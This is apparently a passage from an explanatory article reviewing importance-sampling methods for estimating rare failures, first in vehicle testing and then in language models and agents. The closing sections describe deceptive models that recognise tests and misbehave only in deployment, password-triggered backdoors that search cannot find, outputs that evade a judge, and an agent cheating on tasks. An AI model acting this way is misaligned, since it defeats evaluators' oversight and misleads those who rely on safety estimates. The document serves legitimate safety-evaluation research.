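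To check whether the simulated failures are real, the assessor could select 20 of them at random, with probability proportional to importance weight, and reproduce them on a track with dummy vehicles. If five turn out to be safe, about a quarter of the estimated failure probability is spurious, with a standard error of about ten percentage points. The assessor would also have to reproduce some near misses that the simulator labelled safe, because the first test can only reveal overestimates.

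An assessor could test the search for failure modes by adding a fault to a copy of the software, such as making it ignore white trucks in low sun, without telling the team that makes the estimate. If the fault should add 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability and the new estimate does not rise, the procedure has missed it. EU authorities already do something similar when they feed false signals to a vehicle's components to check how it reacts.

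The assessor could also ask the developer to run the same procedure on the old version of the software, which is already on the road. The developer would submit the expected number of crashes, by type and severity, before seeing the fleet's figures for the period. If the procedure predicts 60 crashes and the fleet has 127, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and the estimate for the new version is probably too low as well.

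## Applying the method to language models and AI agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt always produces the same response, so only the choice of prompt is random. Chat products usually draw each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

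The failure probability in normal use combines both kinds of randomness:

p = Σ f(c) · r(c),

where f(c) is how often users send prompt c and r(c) is the probability that the response to it is a failure. Most researchers so far have built a proposal for either the prompts or the responses, and left the other alone.

### Searching over prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small models that always chose the most probable token. Each prompt was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently from a list such as English words or fragments of Python code. A failure occurred when the model chose a particular target token next. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model 65,536 times.

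One of the two importance samplers exponentially tilts the distribution of each prompt token. It multiplies a token's nominal probability by exp(s/T), where s is the token's average effect on the model's score for the target and T sets the strength of the tilt. The sampler estimates s from gradients. Because the tokens stay independent, this proposal works poorly when the target appears only if, for example, two prompt tokens match. The other sampler gives each whole prompt a density proportional to its nominal probability times exp(S/T), where S is the model's score for the target on that prompt. It draws prompts from this density using a random walk that replaces one token at a time.

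Both samplers beat plain Monte Carlo and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The independent version did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have those true values. On the same benchmark, they found that both samplers often return zero for the rarest targets. The reference values for these targets are also rough, because 4.3 billion plain runs contain only about four cases of an event with probability 10⁻⁹, which gives a relative error of almost 50 percent.

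An importance sampler has to find prompts that cause failures, and Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No feasible search will find an input that produces a given hash, but anyone can calculate the hash's probability by treating the output as random.

### Errors in school mathematics

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used more realistic prompts. They took nine school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated about 100,000 equally likely versions of each problem. They then used the cross-entropy method to fit a separate distribution to each variable. Because they had no severity score, they refitted the proposal in each round to the versions the model had answered wrongly, and left it unchanged if there were none. The final proposal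 was a defensive mixture.

This works when errors cluster. On a juggling problem, for example, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues asked each question several times and took the majority answer, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. The table shows how many times more test problems plain Monte Carlo needed than importance sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. The count for importance sampling includes the problems used to learn the proposal.

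| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The factor of 156 comes from a problem on which Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. It is also the best result from many combinations of settings, and a tester could not have known beforehand which combination to pick. In the last row, errors were common (2.6 percent with 16 votes) and spread over many versions, so the proposal had nothing to concentrate on.

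Even a few scattered errors limit the gain. If the 18 percent of gpt-oss-20b's errors that did not involve 2/7 were spread evenly over all the other versions, no proposal could reduce the number of tests by more than a factor of 1/0.18, or 5.6. Kim and colleagues report factors of 4.5 to 5.4 for that problem with 24 votes.

The "five nines" in the title of Kim and colleagues' paper refers to a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but the rates they measured were mostly 10⁻⁴ or higher. On one problem, the three models were all more than 99.9 percent accurate, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025 to 0.061 percent. When a model made no errors, they could report only an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is what a million error-free plain tests would give.

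### Sampling from a steered copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and studied the responses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

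They used a steered copy of the model under test as their proposal, shifting its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. The weight of a response is a product of one factor per token: the original model's probability for that token divided by the proposal's. To keep the weights moderate, they mixed the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switched to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that every later factor is 1. Feng and colleagues limited the weights in their highway work in much the same way.

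In an ideal case, importance sampling could need thousands of times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. Suppose a model starts to comply with a request with probability 0.0002, and half of the responses that start this way are harmful, so the probability p of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴. A proposal that raises the chance of starting to comply to one half, then samples the rest of the response from the original model, gives a harmful response in a quarter of draws, each with weight 0.0004. Estimating p with a relative error of 10 percent then takes 300 draws instead of a million. Real harmful answers come in many wordings, and steering a model raises the probability of some much more than others, which makes the weights unequal and reduces the gain. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, and about 500 samples for probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

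Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 plain samples, but this check is weak for low probabilities. If a request has a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a harmful response, 10,000 samples contain one harmful response on average and none 37 percent of the time. They left out requests with none, so the lowest possible reference value was 10⁻⁴. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10 percent chance of entering the comparison, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

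Some of the estimates are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. From ten thousand safe responses, we can infer only that the probability of an unsafe response is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the steered copy rarely produced the wordings in which Phi-4 is most likely to comply, the true probability could be millions of times higher than the estimate without the check revealing it.

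Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. The request with an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² had one rewording with an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times as high. Error in the lower figure may explain part of the gap. The higher figures are more credible, because plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful responses within fewer samples. If users chose equally among the 26 wordings and only that rewording ever produced a harmful response, the average probability would be 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a request that many people will phrase differently.

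They used the spread of the estimates to account for prompts they had not tested. If a share F of prompts has a failure probability below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts reaches that level is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and 1,000 new prompts, that chance is 63 percent. The calculation assumes that new prompts resemble the tested ones.

### Tests with known answers

Harmful responses that occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ are too rare to count, so *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses harmless events, such as whether a chosen token appears in the next 50. The model's output includes that token's probability at every position, whether or not the token is drawn. Summing these probabilities up to the token's first appearance, then averaging the sums over ordinary runs, gives an unbiased reference value for the event's probability.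 If a token has probability 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, every run contributes 10⁻⁹ to the average, even though the token almost never appears.

Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model, retrained to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, even counting the training. Individual estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error across repetitions averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Training also used the target token's own probability, an unusually good guide.

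In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) find rare responses using Markov chains, which repeatedly modify existing responses. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events and found no examples of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models after extra training meant to suppress a fault. In their main example, the fault is code that compares two secret values in a way that can leak information through its running time. They reversed and exaggerated the change that the extra training made to the token probabilities, which is a form of exponential tilting. At the strength they chose, 124 of 1,024 responses had the fault.

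They estimate p from these failures both by ordinary reweighting and by extrapolation. For the extrapolation, they measure how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of the tilt, then extend a straight line back to the trained model, 5.5 steps away. If the logarithm fell by 1.7 per step, for instance, the estimate would be 0.121 · exp(−9.35), or about 10⁻⁵, and a 10 percent error in the slope would change it by a factor of 2.5.

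Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the fault takes a single form. In complete functions the fault takes several forms, which the tilted model did not always reproduce, and reweighting sometimes produced large errors. Extrapolation avoided these large errors, but it is unbiased only if the line is straight. For 37 of 41 targets, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

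### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that samples all text from the original model rather than from a proposal distribution. At set points, the algorithm pauses, groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, and gives each group about the same number of continuations.

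Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have weight 0.01, and two of them look risky. The algorithm replaces the two with 50 copies and cuts the other 98 to 50. Each risky copy now has weight 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each of the others 0.98/50 = 0.0196, so the weights still sum to 1. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the responses that fail. This estimate is unbiased however the algorithm groups the responses, but bad groups increase its variance.

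In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples. The table shows each method's relative error, calculated from the spread of those runs, and the relative error of plain Monte Carlo, 1/√(np).

| Method | Average estimate | Relative error of one run | Gain over plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
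| Plain Monte Carlo | not run at this size | 237% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, best settings | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 161% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score alone | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 386% | 0.4 |
| Steered copy, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 300% | 0.6 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of the 40 runs was close to the reference value, differing by 4 percent for the best settings and 35 percent for the steered copy. But the errors in single runs are so large that these averages are uncertain by about 25 and 47 percent respectively, which is too much to rank the methods by them. The gain of 2.2 is modest, and it required choosing among several ways of grouping.

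Failures were common on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with rates between 0.25 and 3.8 percent. In two of the three categories that Liu and colleagues show, the estimates varied at least as much as plain counts from the same 1,024 samples would have. In the rarest category, the estimates varied less than half as much as plain counts would have, though over only five runs.

The clearest advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its samples stay useful when the definition of harm widens. On another story prompt, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When the weighted ensemble grouped responses by the model's internal activity, its old samples estimated the new probability to within about 2 percent. The estimate from the steered copy's old samples was 58 percent too low, because the copy had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

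### What would replace the traffic model

For a single prompt, the model's own token probabilities define the nominal distribution of responses exactly, whereas in driving the nominal distribution comes from a traffic model fitted to recordings. The distribution of prompts is harder to specify. Wu and Hilton used random tokens, Kim and colleagues gave every version of a problem the same probability, and Angell and colleagues took their requests from a benchmark. None of these distributions describes what users send, and Angell and colleagues say that a model of ordinary users' prompts would be an extremely valuable next step.

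In a conversation, the prompts also depend on what the model has already written. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose drawing the user's replies from a simulator and computing the weight from the language model's probabilities alone. The probabilities of the user's replies cancel, as the physics does in a physical simulation. The same is true of the web pages and files that an agent reads, if they respond to the same actions in the same way under the original and sampling distributions. A tester therefore needs a way to sample the responses of users and environments, but doesn't need to know their probability densities.

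This helps less if the danger comes from the situation. If an agent fails only on a kind of request that appears once in a million conversations, a tester who doesn't change what users ask will need about a million conversations to see one failure. Raising the share of such requests requires knowing how often they occur in real use. A developer could count them in the logs of an existing product, but people may use a new product differently.

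The methods also differ in the access they need. Steering a copy requires access to the model's internals, and weighting its responses requires token probabilities. An outside assessor may have neither. Kim and colleagues altered the prompts, so they needed only the model's answers. An assessor could therefore use their method on a closed model.

### Severity scores and judges

A driving simulator can compute the time to collision at every step, but an agent has either deleted important data or it hasn't, and most safe runs show no sign of having come close. Yang and colleagues note that the ideal score would be the probability of eventual failure given the text so far. Computing it requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens.

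They suggest guiding the search with a step that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. Every important route to the failure must include that step. If an agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, a proposal trained to issue delete commands will seldom produce runs that overwrite data, and the few it does produce may have huge weights. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look normal even when the sample is missing whole routes to failure.

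Detecting a failure is harder as well. A simulator can directly detect when two cars touch, but most studies of harmful text rely on another language model to judge each response. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, the estimate will be near 10⁻³, about 100 times too high. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge flags a response. People could review a sample of flagged responses, drawn in proportion to their importance weights, but this would not reveal failures the judge missed. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

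### Long outputs and many turns

The importance weight is a product of per-token factors, so it degenerates as responses get longer. For example, a proposal that differs only slightly from the original model might have a mean squared factor of 1.01 per token.

| Tokens written by the proposal | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 145 |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10²¹ |

Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. An agent that runs for hours may write many thousands. If a model reasons before answering, the importance weight has to include the reasoning, even if the judge scores only the answer. Angell and colleagues use token-by-token mixing, which, like any defensive mixture applied at every step, gives little protection over outputs this long.

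Returning to the original model after 20 tokens works when the start of a response determines whether it will be harmful, as with a refusal. An agent may instead go wrong at its 300th action, after a test has failed or it has found a password in a file. The tester would have to apply steering only near such moments, as Feng and colleagues did in traffic, and would need a way to recognise them in advance. None of the estimates described here comes from an agent working over many turns, so it is still unknown whether importance sampling can measure an agent's rarest failures.

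Some failures are common enough to estimate by plain counting, so a developer has little reason to build a proposal distribution for them. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's test of its o1 model on 100,000 synthetic prompts, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17 percent of the responses, or about 170. That is enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of 8 percent. If an agent cheated on 1 percent of its tasks, plain counting would reach a relative error of 10 percent with 9,900 runs.

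### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a car's braking software usually does not. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model uses clues about whether it is in training or deployment to behave well only in training. A tester would find this hard to rule out. If a new version of an agent misbehaved less often in tests, but its outputs stated more often that it was being tested, the lower rate could reflect a safer model, better recognition of tests, or both.

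Suppose a model fails with probability r when it takes a situation to be real, never fails when it suspects a test, and recognises a fraction t of tests. The measured failure probability is then r(1 − t), which is a tenth of the true rate if the model recognises 90 percent of tests and a thousandth if it recognises 99.9 percent. If the model can recognise every test prompt, the support condition fails, because the proposal never produces situations convincing enough for the model to misbehave.

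Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution that gives some probability to every prompt that could occur in deployment, and estimating how often it would do something catastrophic. The sampler would still have to find the prompts that cause the failure. If a model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain password, and stored only the password's hash, no feasible search would find that prompt and the estimate would be zero.
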